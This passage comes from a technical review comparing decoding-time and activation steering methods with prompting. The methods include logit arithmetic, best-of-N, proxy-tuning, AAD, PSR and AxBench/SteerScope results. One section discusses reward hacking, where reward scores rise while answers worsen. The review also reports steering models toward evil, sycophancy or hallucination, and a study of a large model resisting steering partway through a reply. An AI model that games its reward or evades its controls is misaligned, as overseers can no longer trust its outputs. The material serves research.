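The formula gives the reference model at $\lambda = 0$ and the aligned model at $\lambda = 1$. Values between 0 and 1 weaken the effect of preference training, and values above 1 exaggerate it. If the reference logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the aligned ones are 1, 1 and 1, the third token, "Hey", has a probability of 19% at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 67% at $\lambda = 2$. Dong and colleagues use the same formula to contrast two system prompts, with the prompts in place of the two models and $\lambda = 1 + \alpha$.

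For complete answers, changing $\lambda$ is mathematically equivalent to retraining with a KL penalty of $\beta/\lambda$. Applying it token by token is an approximation, but Liu, Guo and colleagues found that it behaved very similarly to a retrained model. They suggest using it to find a promising penalty, then training one model with that penalty. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) instead trains a single model to imitate the mixed distribution, which avoids running two models for every token.

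The simplest score requires no second model. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, compare how often each token appears in texts with the target quality and in other texts. In their politeness data, "Thanks", "help" and "please" are among the most characteristic tokens of polite requests. At every step, their method, SWAI, takes the model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores. This multiplies a favoured token's odds against any token without the bonus by about 4.5. Restricting the bonus to likely tokens prevents the model from writing "please" where the word makes no sense.

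### Choosing among complete answers

Best-of-N leaves the token probabilities unchanged. The model writes $N$ complete answers, a reward model scores them, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. Best-of-N doesn't require a value estimate because the reward model scores only complete answers.

There is a limit to how far this can move a model from its original distribution:

$$\text{KL} \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

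The bound follows from ranking all answers by reward. A random answer has a rank $u$ that is uniform between 0 and 1, where 1 is the best. The highest of $N$ random ranks has density $N u^{N-1}$, and the average of $\log(N u^{N-1})$ under that density equals the right-hand side. Ties can only reduce the divergence. The bound is 0.19 for two samples, 1.84 for 16 and 3.17 for 64. Reaching 10 would take about 60,000 samples, so best-of-N takes a lot of compute but is fairly conservative.

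Best-of-N also achieves high reward for the amount it drifts from the original model. Mudgal and colleagues found that it gave more reward than a standard form of reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence, a measure of that drift. They also cite theoretical work showing that best-of-N is almost optimal for the KL-regularised objective.

The blockwise version of controlled decoding combines best-of-N with a prefix scorer. The model writes $K$ short continuations, the program keeps the one with the highest estimated value, and the process repeats from there. Mudgal and colleagues tested this on a small PaLM 2 model from Google. When the reward was the length of the reply, six continuations per block did about as well as best-of-N with 50 complete answers. When the reward was helpfulness and harmlessness, choosing blocks produced a substantial improvement, but token-by-token steering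 offered little over other methods, and neither matched best-of-N. Length is much easier to predict from an unfinished reply than helpfulness, which probably explains part of the difference between the two rewards.

Pan and colleagues describe two other methods that search more widely. TreeBoN expands several promising partial answers and drops the weak ones. In RAIN, the model evaluates its own text and can go back to rewrite it.

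### When a higher score means a worse answer

All these methods depend on a score that only approximates what people want. Pushing that score too high can make the answers worse, a problem known as reward over-optimisation or reward hacking.

Suppose a reward model scores ordinary answers correctly but greatly overrates one odd kind of answer, which the language model produces once in 200 attempts. The chance that the candidates include such an answer is about 1% with best-of-2 and 63% with best-of-200, and the reward model will select it whenever it appears. Drawing more samples gives better ordinary candidates, but it also makes the reward model more likely to select an answer it overrates.

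Human judgements show the same pattern. In an earlier experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, described by Liu, Guo and colleagues, people compared summaries from models that had drifted by different amounts from their starting point. The summaries improved at first as the reward increased, then got worse as the models overfitted it. Mudgal and colleagues limited their comparisons to KL divergences below 10 because earlier work had found clear signs of overfitting beyond that. This is a useful warning level for their setting, but KL divergence measures only how much a model has changed, so a model can become much worse with a small divergence if the change is in the wrong place.

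Logit arithmetic can go wrong in the same way. When Liu, Guo and colleagues asked a small aligned model, Zephyr-7b, how to make a fake credit card, it gave a warning at $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 10$ it still refused, but words ran together and the text started to lose coherence. In An and colleagues' work, texts matched the requested reading level in 65% of cases with a logit bonus of 1.0 and 85% with 1.5, but accuracy fell at 2.0 and 2.5.

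A more thorough search does not necessarily help. Berdoz and colleagues tried to improve their method with beam search, which keeps several partial answers and extends the best ones. On one dataset, scores fell rapidly as they kept more partial answers. They solved this by steering only where the model was uncertain about the next token, since an obvious next token usually needs no correction.

An aligned model may start closer to this problem because its preference training has already moved it towards a learned reward. Steering with a similar reward moves it further in the same direction.

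### Gains on base models

Proxy-tuning's main results, published in 2024, are for Llama 2 base models. Liu, Han and colleagues steered the 70-billion-parameter base model using the difference between the token predictions of the 7-billion-parameter chat and base models. Averaged over five measures, this closed 88% of the performance gap between the 70-billion-parameter base model and its chat version.

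| Test | 70B base | 70B base with proxy-tuning | 7B chat alone | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions (win rate) | 3.7% | 88.0% | 82.5% | 90.4% |
| School mathematics (accuracy) | 9.6% | 32.0% | 23.0% | 51.8% |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice (accuracy) | 42.3% | 59.2% | 55.9% | 68.3% |
| Toxic continuations (lower is better) | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The results behind this average vary widely by task. Proxy-tuning closed nearly all the gap on open-ended instructions but only about half of it in mathematics. On instructions, the small chat model alone achieved most of the improvement, so the larger base model contributed relatively little. On programming tasks, a 13B base model steered by a 7B coding expert did worse than the expert alone.

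Proxy-tuning did beat the 70B chat model on open-ended misleading questions, where 92.3% of its answers were true, compared with 85.8% for the chat model. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that leaving the weights alone may preserve knowledge that fine-tuning damages. But the other results give someone who already has the 70B chat model no reason to replace it with a steered base model.

An and colleagues included a prompt baseline in their January 2026 study, but they also used base models. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite news articles at an elementary, intermediate or advanced reading level, and GPT-4o classified the reading level of each result. The model also rewrote requests to be polite, neutral or impolite.

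| Method on Llama 3.1 8B base | Correct reading level | Correct politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 37.1% | 56.7% |
| GeDi (reweights tokens with a small trained classifier model) | 39.0% | 22.1% |
| DExperts | 35.1% | 68.8% |
| SWAI | 84.5% | 77.2% |

Other judges support the reading-level result. A second language model gave a similar score, and three human annotators recognised the intended level in 63% to 78% of cases, depending on the level. Shuffling the token scores reduced accuracy by at least 25 points on both tasks, so the improvement depends on choosing the right words.

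The prompt baseline is weak. Guessing among three reading levels would be right a third of the time, so the prompted model was barely responding to the instruction, as one would expect from a base model. An aligned model of the same size would probably do much better with the same prompt, and the study does not show how much SWAI would improve on that. On the politeness task, the steered text also had a higher perplexity than the prompted text (25.9 against 18.6), which suggests less natural wording.

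### Gains on models with preference training

In one experiment, Mudgal and colleagues applied blockwise controlled decoding to a model already trained for helpfulness and harmlessness with direct preference optimisation (DPO), without retraining the prefix scorer. The combination gave the best balance of win rate and KL divergence, but it only narrowly beat controlled decoding on the original model, and only at higher divergences. The gain in efficiency was clearer, since at a total divergence of about 5, half from DPO and half from steering, the combination needed 8 continuations per block, while steering alone needed 32 for a similar result. With four samples, ordinary best-of-N on the DPO model worked as well as the blockwise method.

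The most detailed evidence comes from Alignment-Aware Decoding (AAD), which Berdoz and colleagues designed specifically for models trained with DPO. It starts from a weakness in the KL-regularised target. For two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the formula gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi^*(y_2|x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)} + \frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

If the reference model is much more likely to produce the worse answer, the aligned model can be too, even when training works perfectly. Suppose $y_1$ scores one point higher than $y_2$ but is one-tenth as likely under the reference model. At $\beta = 1$, the aligned model is still about 3.7 times as likely to produce $y_2$ as $y_1$.

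AAD removes this inherited preference by choosing the token whose probability increased most in relative terms during DPO:

$$y_t = \arg\max_{v \in \mathcal{V}_\alpha} \log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(v|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(v|x,y_{<t})}$$

$\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model after supervised fine-tuning and before DPO. The set $\mathcal{V}_\alpha$ contains the tokens whose probability under the DPO model is at least $\alpha$ times that of its most likely token, and Berdoz and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1. In the earlier example with $\beta = 1$, the three probabilities changed by factors of 0.46, 1.26 and 3.43. All three tokens pass the filter, so AAD picks the third, which has the largest factor, while greedy decoding (always taking the most likely token) picks the second. Without the filter, AAD would instead pick a nonsensical token if its probability had risen tenfold, from one in a million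 to one in 100,000.

Berdoz and colleagues first trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on six preference datasets. They compared AAD with greedy decoding before and after DPO, with best-of-2, and with emulated fine-tuning (EFT). EFT amplifies the difference between the same two models as AAD but samples from a mixture of them. AAD and EFT each run two models for every token, so they need an amount of computation comparable to best-of-2. AAD received the highest average reward in all 24 combinations of model and dataset.

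The test on OLMo 2, a family of open models with extensive preference training, is more relevant to people who use existing aligned models. In this test, GPT-4 Turbo compared answers to 805 requests.

| AAD compared with | AAD's win rate on OLMo 2 7B | AAD's win rate on OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding before DPO | 91.6% | 93.9% |
| Greedy decoding after DPO | 71.5% | 75.2% |
| Best-of-2 | 64.6% | 65.2% |
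| EFT | 58.1% | 55.8% |

Output-level steering can therefore improve the answers of a model that has already had preference training. Much of the advantage over greedy decoding seems to come simply from using the difference between the two models, because EFT does nearly as well. The two models have to match, though. When Berdoz and colleagues subtracted the logits of an unrelated small Llama model instead, the average reward on one dataset was 2.8 at best, compared with 5.9 for AAD and 2.6 for greedy decoding.

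The size of the gain also depends on who judges it. Forty people made 502 comparisons of answers from a 3B Llama model and preferred AAD to greedy DPO decoding 58.7% of the time. If the comparisons were split evenly among the four baselines, about 125 involved greedy DPO decoding, and the margin of error is roughly nine points. For the same kind of model, AAD won 72% of comparisons by a reward model's scores and 76% in GPT-4's evaluation. The gap between these two measures was much wider for the smallest Qwen model after training on one dataset, where AAD beat greedy decoding in 84% of cases by the reward model's scores but in only 44% in GPT-4's evaluation. That looks like reward over-optimisation, since the reward score rose but the answers apparently did not improve.

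Part of the preference may be for longer answers. When asked to put a thermostat into a product category, the DPO model answered "Smart Home" with greedy decoding, while AAD produced a full sentence explaining the choice. Berdoz and colleagues count this as more helpful, but someone filling in a spreadsheet would want the two words. Mudgal and colleagues found that steering for helpfulness and harmlessness also made replies longer. Adding a length penalty kept the length constant but lowered the win rate.

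AAD's lead over the other methods shrank when Berdoz and colleagues trained 1B and 3B Llama models by updating all the weights, instead of using LoRA as they had for the first set of models. EFT received a higher reward than AAD in three of the twelve combinations. They explain that full fine-tuning puts more of the preference signal into the model itself. However, AAD still clearly outperformed the other methods on the OLMo models, which had also been fully fine-tuned, so full fine-tuning does not always remove the benefit.

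The type of training also matters, because AAD relies on the relation between a DPO model and its reference. With models trained by PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, AAD improved results on two datasets, but on a third its average reward was 3.0, compared with 7.2 for greedy decoding. A developer whose model has gone through several kinds of post-training cannot assume that the ratio still indicates better answers.

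A developer can also train some of AAD's gain into the model's weights. Berdoz and colleagues used AAD's answers as the preferred examples in a new round of DPO. With ordinary greedy decoding, the better of two retrained versions beat the original model in about 62% of comparisons on each of two datasets. A second round made the results worse.

All the decoding methods in these comparisons received the same requests, and no baseline added an instruction to the prompt, such as "explain your choice" or "answer at the reader's level". AAD also has no setting for a particular style. It strengthens whatever general preferences the model learned during DPO, so a user who wants something different needs another reward or another pair of models.

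## Does activation steering beat a good prompt on an aligned model?

The tests of output-level steering on aligned models did not compare it with the obvious alternative, a written instruction. Research on activation steering has made that comparison since January 2025, when Wu and colleagues released AxBench. Prompting outperformed activation steering in the AxBench paper. Some newer steering methods now score higher than prompting on AxBench, but they also do more damage to the model's other abilities.

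### What AxBench measured

Earlier benchmarks covered only a few steering methods on small tasks. Wu and colleagues wanted a test with many concepts and long, open-ended replies. They steered the aligned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B at two layers each. For each of these four settings, they sampled 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or code with syntax errors, from the automatically written labels of SAE features.

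For the prompt baseline, another language model writes an instruction for each concept, telling Gemma to work the concept into its replies. Gemma receives this instruction followed by an ordinary request, for example to write a poem. With activation steering, Gemma receives only the request, and the concept has to come from changes to its activations.

AxBench has a language model rate each reply from 0 to 2 for concept, relevance and fluency, then takes the harmonic mean, as *DIAL* does. A fluent, relevant reply scores 1.5 if it only partly includes the concept and 0 if it omits it. An average of 0.75 could therefore mean that half the replies partly included the concept and half omitted it.

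Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, list the scores for layer 20, which Wu and colleagues tested in both models.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 (learned vector) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

Prompting came first and fine-tuning second in the overall ranking. ReFT-r1 was the only steering method that came close to either, and at this layer of the larger model it slightly beat LoRA. Difference in means, which much of the earlier research used, scored less than a third as much as prompting. But prompting scored only a little over half of the maximum on the larger model, which left room for a better method.

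### Better-chosen SAE features

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) responded to the poor result for SAEs, suspecting that the features had the wrong labels. To find better labels, they used posts from eleven forums on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and checked how well a high share predicted each tag. After dropping rare tags and features that seemed to have little influence on the output, they kept up to 50 of the best matches between a feature and a tag.

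They then steered Gemma-2-9B with these features, choosing a separate strength for each. On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in Wu and colleagues' results. Randomly chosen features with their original labels scored about as badly as before, so the improvement came largely from how the features were selected.

Prompting stayed ahead, and its own score rose too, possibly because a tag such as "baseball" is easier to understand than a typical SAE label. LoRA is also a weak baseline on this model, scoring 0.602 against the prompt's 1.075 at layer 20. The gap between feature steering and prompting mostly closed on the concept score alone, so the remaining difference is mainly in relevance and fluency. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model.

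Their procedure selects the concepts as well as the features, because it tests a tag only if some feature matches it well. A developer who needs one particular behaviour may find no good feature for it. The result is therefore better evidence of what SAE features can do at their best than of how often they will be useful.

### Imitating a prompt inside the model

Heyman and Vandeputte started from the prompt's success. An instruction in the context changes the model's activations on every later token, so a prompt is a kind of activation steering. If researchers can measure those changes, they can train a small module to reproduce them.

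To measure them, they let the model write a reply with the instruction, for instance to be sycophantic. They then run the model over this same reply twice, with and without the instruction, and subtract the activations at each token $i$:

$$\Delta_i = h_i^{\text{with}} - h_i^{\text{without}}$$

Within a reply, $\Delta_i$ is large at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could turn towards or away from flattery, and close to zero at many other tokens. A fixed steering vector does not vary from token to token.

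Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), learns a direction $z$ together with a rule for how strongly to apply it:

$$h_i' = h_i + \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(h_i \cdot w + b)\,z$$

The module computes the strength at each position from the activation $h_i$, using the vector $w$ and the number $b$. If $h_i \cdot w + b$ is 3 at the start of a sentence and −1 in the middle of a word, the module adds $3\alpha z$ at the first position and nothing at the second. The user can still set the overall strength $\alpha$. One version acts at a single layer, and another has a separate direction and rule at every layer.

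Training adjusts these numbers to minimise the squared difference between the module's activations and those the prompt produced. An alternative objective is to make the prompted reply more likely, without matching activations. In the personality tests, Heyman and Vandeputte first discarded incoherent replies and those in which the prompt had failed. The module is therefore trained only on the prompt's successes, so it could outperform the prompt.

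The module can imitate the effect of a prompt on activations very closely. When tested on sycophancy in a small Llama model, the all-layer module produced activations from layer 10 onwards that were closer to the prompted ones than the activations from two differently worded sycophancy prompts were to each other.

### Where the imitation beats the prompt

The clearest gains came in tests of personality traits. Heyman and Vandeputte steered three aligned models towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. A judge model scored how strongly the replies showed the trait, and another scored their coherence. For a fair comparison, Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted the strength of each steering method until its coherence matched that of the prompt. The table gives the average trait score at that strength, out of 100.

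| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| All-layer PSR | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Learned fixed vectors at all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Difference in means at one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |

PSR beat the prompt by 12 points on Qwen, but by only about one point on the two Llama models, where the prompt had almost reached the maximum score. Fixed vectors did nearly as well as PSR when they acted at every layer and learned from the prompt's activations, so varying the steering strength from token to token explains only part of PSR's success. This variation mattered more when steering a single layer, where PSR scored 74.7 on the 8B Llama model and a fixed vector trained in the same way scored 50.1.

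On AxBench, all-layer PSR scored 0.871 on the 2B model and 1.120 on the 9B model, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for the prompt. HyperSteer narrowly beat the prompt too, with 0.742 and 1.091. PSR scored higher because its replies included the concept more fully, but on the 2B model they were also noticeably less relevant. The training data may have helped PSR too, because a more capable language model wrote AxBench's example replies. PSR could therefore learn from better replies than Gemma would have written, while the prompt baseline depended on Gemma's own ability to follow an instruction.

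### Where it cannot copy the prompt

PSR did less well on IFEval, a set of requests whose requirements a program can check. Heyman and Vandeputte tested twelve types of format requirement on four models. Without the instruction or any steering, the models met the requirements 7% to 12% of the time. The table compares the prompt with two uses of PSR, both trained to make correct replies more likely.

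| Model | Prompt | All-layer PSR, no instruction | Prompt and single-layer PSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5% | 69.0% | 89.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.8% | 68.7% | 83.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8% | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.7% | 71.9% | 93.1% |

On its own, PSR came close to the prompt on three models and fell well behind on Gemma-2-9B. Part of the gap comes from five of the twelve instruction types, which include a detail that changes from one request to the next. For example, "Include two sections" and "Include three sections" belong to the same type, but a single trained direction can't represent the number. When Heyman and Vandeputte left these types out, all-layer PSR beat the prompt on three of the four models.

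For several instruction types, though, training barely reduced the difference between PSR's activations and the prompt's. A prompt can apparently make changes that need more than one direction per layer. The alternative training objective worked better in most of these settings, since it lets the module produce the right output without matching the prompt's activations.

The last column matters most for someone who already uses a good prompt. Adding single-layer PSR to the instruction raised accuracy by between 7 and 24 percentage points, more than the four points that *DIAL* found on its own set of checkable requests. Coherence fell by up to 6 points out of 100, though by only 0.2 on Gemma-2-9B. This is good evidence that steering can improve on a prompt alone, at least for simple, recurring requirements that a developer can train for in advance. The test did not measure whether steering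 made the models worse at other tasks, such as mathematics, or easier to misuse.

### Counting more kinds of damage

Yang and colleagues built the SteerScope evaluation suite to measure such losses. They compared 23 methods on the aligned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Nineteen of these steer activations, and the other four are two kinds of prompt, LoRA and full fine-tuning. In the stronger prompt baseline, which follows AxBench, a language model writes a separate instruction for each concept. The simpler one uses a fixed sentence that demands content related to the concept, even if it makes no sense.

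SteerScope has 15 metrics. One is AxBench's concept score, and eleven measure side effects. The side-effect metrics include AxBench's relevance and fluency scores, and tests of language understanding, general knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness and the ability to follow checkable instructions. They also include two measures of social bias, how often the model complies with harmful requests, and how often it refuses harmless ones. The remaining three metrics cover other languages and the dependence on training data.

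To combine the side effects, Yang and colleagues compare each metric with its value for the unsteered model, divide the loss by the metric's full range, and average the eleven results:

$$\text{composite} = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} \frac{\text{loss}_j}{\text{range}_j}$$

If relevance fell by 0.44 on its two-point scale and nothing else changed, the composite would be 0.22/11, or 0.02. At the strength with the best AxBench score, all-layer PSR raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. The average loss on the larger model was therefore 12% of a metric's range, which means that steering damaged either many metrics moderately or a few severely.

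Whenever an activation steering method had a higher concept score than the stronger prompt, it also had a higher composite score, on both models and at every strength tested. For most methods, both scores rose as the strength increased. Methods that learn from the model's output generally had a better trade-off than those that compute a direction from activations, such as difference in means. At low strengths, a few vectors also raised the smaller model's accuracy on an unrelated knowledge test, and reversing those vectors removed the gain or turned it into a loss.

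Equal weights are a debatable choice, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights for each of three ways of drawing them. They counted the prompt as unbeaten if no competitor had both a higher concept score and a lower composite. When every set of weights was equally likely, the prompt was still unbeaten in more than 99.8% of cases on both models. When the draws put most of the weight on a few metrics, this fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger. A developer who cares about only one or two kinds of damage may therefore find a method that beats the prompt.

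The composite can also hide damage, because an improvement in one metric offsets a loss in another. If a vector makes the model comply with 20% more of the harmful requests and refuse 20% fewer of the harmless ones, the average stays the same, although many developers would consider the first change far more serious.

### Other languages and smaller training sets

Yang and colleagues trained each method on English examples, then tested the steered models on requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows results for 50 concepts on Gemma-2-9B. The first four numeric columns give changes from the unsteered model on English requests, on AxBench's 0-to-2 scales. The last column gives the share of the combined gain that remained in the other languages.

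| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Combined gain | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 | 95% |
| Fixed prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 | 86% |
| All-layer PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 | 96% |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 76% |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 94% |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 88% |

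PSR transferred as well as the prompt on this model. On the 2B model, the prompt kept its full effect, while PSR kept 92%, HyperSteer 57% and difference in means 46%. The concept usually still appeared after the change of language, but the rest of the reply often got worse. With HyperSteer on the smaller model, the concept gain stayed at 0.8, while the loss of relevance rose from 0.34 to 0.72.

The share of a gain that a method keeps can be misleading when the original gain is small. On the 9B model, a linear probe kept 123% of its gain, but that gain was only 0.21 in English, about a fifth of the prompt's.

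The steering methods also differ in how many examples they need. The full training set has 144 labelled replies per concept. HyperSteer and difference in means kept a relatively large part of their effect with only a few examples, while PSR, LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed more. HyperSteer's advantage may come from its shared network, which learns from all concepts together.

In a separate test with 24 examples per concept, PSR's combined gain was lower than the prompt's, at 0.91 against 1.06 on the larger model and 0.63 against 0.79 on the smaller one. PSR's lead on the AxBench score therefore depends on having enough examples, while a prompt needs none. PSR's gain also varied with the choice of examples, with a standard deviation of about 0.12 for a typical concept across five different sets of 24 on the smaller model.

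### Why the verdicts differ

Heyman and Vandeputte's results agree with those of Yang and colleagues more than the two papers' conclusions suggest. In both studies, all-layer PSR trained on the full training set beats the prompt on AxBench's combined score. That score covers two kinds of side effect, on relevance and on fluency. SteerScope measures nine more, and by those measures PSR's advantage comes with unwanted side effects.

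The choice of strength matters for the same reason. Yang and colleagues report PSR's composite at the strength that maximises the AxBench score, which doesn't penalise harm to mathematics or changes in refusals. A lower strength would generally reduce both the damage and the concept score. In the personality tests, Heyman and Vandeputte matched the prompt's coherence, which makes the comparison fair on coherence but doesn't control for other side effects.

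In SteerScope's result, PSR produces more of the concept than the prompt but also causes more damage, so neither is better on both counts. Developers who are satisfied with the prompt's effect have no reason to switch. If they need a stronger effect, they might accept the damage, but they should try a more forceful prompt first. On the 9B model, the fixed prompt raised the concept score slightly more than PSR did and kept the text fluent, although the replies lost more relevance.

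Prompts may do less damage because the model doesn't have to follow an instruction where it doesn't apply. For example, a model instructed to mention bridges can still answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter when asked to, but a fixed vector keeps steering the output toward bridges. PSR can reduce the steering strength, but its rule uses only the current token's activation, while the model can use its whole network to determine when an instruction applies.

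These comparisons have weaknesses that affect both steering and prompting. The concepts come from SAE labels, and the AxBench instructions require them even where they seem out of place. Few users want an unrelated concept added to an answer, such as a bridge in tax advice, and results for such targets may not carry over to a warmer tone or a simpler explanation. The personality traits are closer to real uses of steering, and PSR did well on them, but they include evil and hallucination, which most developers would want to reduce.

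The judges are language models, which agree only moderately with people. Yang and colleagues cite a check from AxBench in which five people each rated 30 replies. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.58 with the people's, about the same as between one person and another (0.57). This correlation accounts for only a third of the variation in scores. Averaging over thousands of replies removes random errors but would not remove any bias towards one method. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the judge had given a concept score of zero to several replies on the right topic. Their trial with students found no clear sign that the judge favoured a method, but it was too small to rule this out.

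### Do newer and larger models change the result?

All the models in these comparisons have 9 billion parameters or fewer, and Gemma 2 dates from 2024. Steering may work better on newer and larger models, which Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) found more steerable across hundreds of concepts. Their study, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, published in *Science* in 2026, introduces a scalable way to extract linear representations of concepts and reports that steering can improve capabilities beyond standard prompting. Radhakrishnan told MIT News that the method can activate concepts "in ways that prompting cannot give you answers to".

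Greater steerability alone does not give steering an advantage over prompting, because larger models also tend to follow instructions better. In Heyman and Vandeputte's figures, the prompt's AxBench score rose by 0.34 from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, while all-layer PSR's rose by 0.25, so PSR's lead shrank from 0.14 to 0.05. In the English test by Yang and colleagues, steering's lead over prompting grew from 0.10 to 0.15. Two sizes of one model family are too few to show a trend, and PSR's composite side effects were about the same on both.

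Steering works outside the Gemma family too. *From Stories to Features* (2026) tested vectors for 1,035 pairs of opposing features on three families of aligned models, using a score adapted from AxBench, and the vectors steered all three. The scores measure a vector's effect when the prompt favours neither feature in the pair.

Larger models may also resist some steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and Servaes (2026) report evidence that Llama 3.3 70B can detect off-topic text caused by steering and correct itself partway through a reply. They steered the model towards "body positions" while it answered a mathematics question. A vector for a friendlier tone would fit most requests far better, so it might not trigger the same correction.

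## How reliable is steering, and what else does it change?

The comparisons with prompting mostly report averages over many requests. A developer who adds a vector to a live assistant also needs to know how often the vector fails on individual requests and which other behaviours it changes.

### One vector on many inputs

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) studies how a steering vector's effect varies from one input to the next. It applies Contrastive Activation Addition to two aligned models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. Most sets test for an attitude or personality trait, such as narcissism or openness.

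For each question, the logit difference is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the opposite answer. The question's steerability here is the slope of a straight line fitted to this difference at seven steering multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. With a slope of 2, raising the multiplier from 0 to 1.5 adds 3 to the difference. If the two answers were equally likely at 0, the one that shows the behaviour now has a probability of about 95%. A negative slope means that the vector makes the behaviour less likely.

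Within every set, the slopes varied widely and some were negative. In several sets, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. An average can hide this. If 55% of questions have a slope of 3 and the other 45% have a slope of −1, the average is 1.2, and the vector appears to work moderately well.

Some of the variation came from the answer format. Although Tan and colleagues had balanced "A" and "B" (or "Yes" and "No") in the training pairs, the models were still easier to steer towards answers with a particular letter or word, and the favoured letter differed between sets. This bias explained much of the variation in some sets and little in others.

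Largely the same behaviours were easy to steer in both models (rank correlation 0.77), so the difficulty seems to depend more on the behaviour and the questions than on the model. When Tan and colleagues added prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, the vectors kept much of their effect, though it was smaller on average. The vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both. This is a limitation, because people usually want steering to produce something the model doesn't already do.

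Learning the vector from its effect on the output might reduce the share of inputs on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect. Methods trained this way generally had a better trade-off in SteerScope, but its scores are also averages, so it is unclear whether they reduce that share.

### Keeping the strength fixed

Researchers can choose a new steering strength for every test, but a deployed assistant usually has to work with one setting. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore used separate data to choose one strength for each method and model, and kept it for all later tests. They tested eight behaviours with multiple-choice questions and set three requirements, which they call gates.

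| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Control | The target answer has an average probability of at least 0.70, at least 0.15 above the unsteered model. Accuracy rises by at least 0.05, and the effect varies little between questions. |
| Other abilities | Accuracy on unrelated tests falls by no more than 0.02. |
| Robustness | Under the worst disturbance, the target answer keeps at least 80% of its normal probability. |

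The benchmark's summary for refusal covers four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and two methods: Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) and inference-time intervention (ITI), which takes its direction from a linear classifier. None of the eight combinations of model and method passed the control gate. On Llama 2 7B Chat, for example, CAA raised the average probability from 0.65 to 0.77, a real gain but smaller than the gate requires. Only CAA passed the gate for preserving other abilities, and it did so on all four models.

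Only CAA on Gemma 7B passed the robustness gate, which is easier to pass for vectors that had little effect to begin with. In every case, the disturbance that lowered the score most was Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. It brought all the scores close to 0.5, which is what guessing between two answers would give. CAA on Gemma fell from 0.58 to 0.48 and so kept 83% of its score, while on Llama 2 7B Chat it fell from 0.77 to 0.51 and kept 66%. Models of this size may also be unable to read an encoded question, in which case the test is weak evidence about steering.

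Ding and colleagues also tested milder disturbances that are closer to ordinary use, such as adding a prompt that described the question as part of an official evaluation, or replacing the answer letters with numbers. The added prompt lowered CAA's hallucination score on Llama 2 7B Chat from 0.78 to 0.67, but raised its refusal score on the 13B version from 0.75 to 0.86. Steering usually still worked after these changes, but its strength shifted unpredictably.

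### Steering whole summaries

A model's choice between two prepared answers is weak evidence of the quality of its longer text. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) tested steering on summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers, using thirteen Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each steering vector was a difference in means computed from 100 contrasting samples.

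Steering worked well for the topic, sentiment and reading difficulty of a summary. Toxicity barely appeared until the steering strength exceeded 2, probably because safety training works against toxic output. By that point, the text was already becoming incoherent.

Steering strengths above 2 or below −2 substantially reduced the quality of the summaries in all the models. In the 8B Llama model, similarity to human-written reference summaries held steady at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 for sentiment, but fell sharply at strengths above 1 for toxicity. A strength of 1 moves the activation by the average distance between the negative and positive examples, so a strength of 2 can easily take it outside the range that ordinary text produces.

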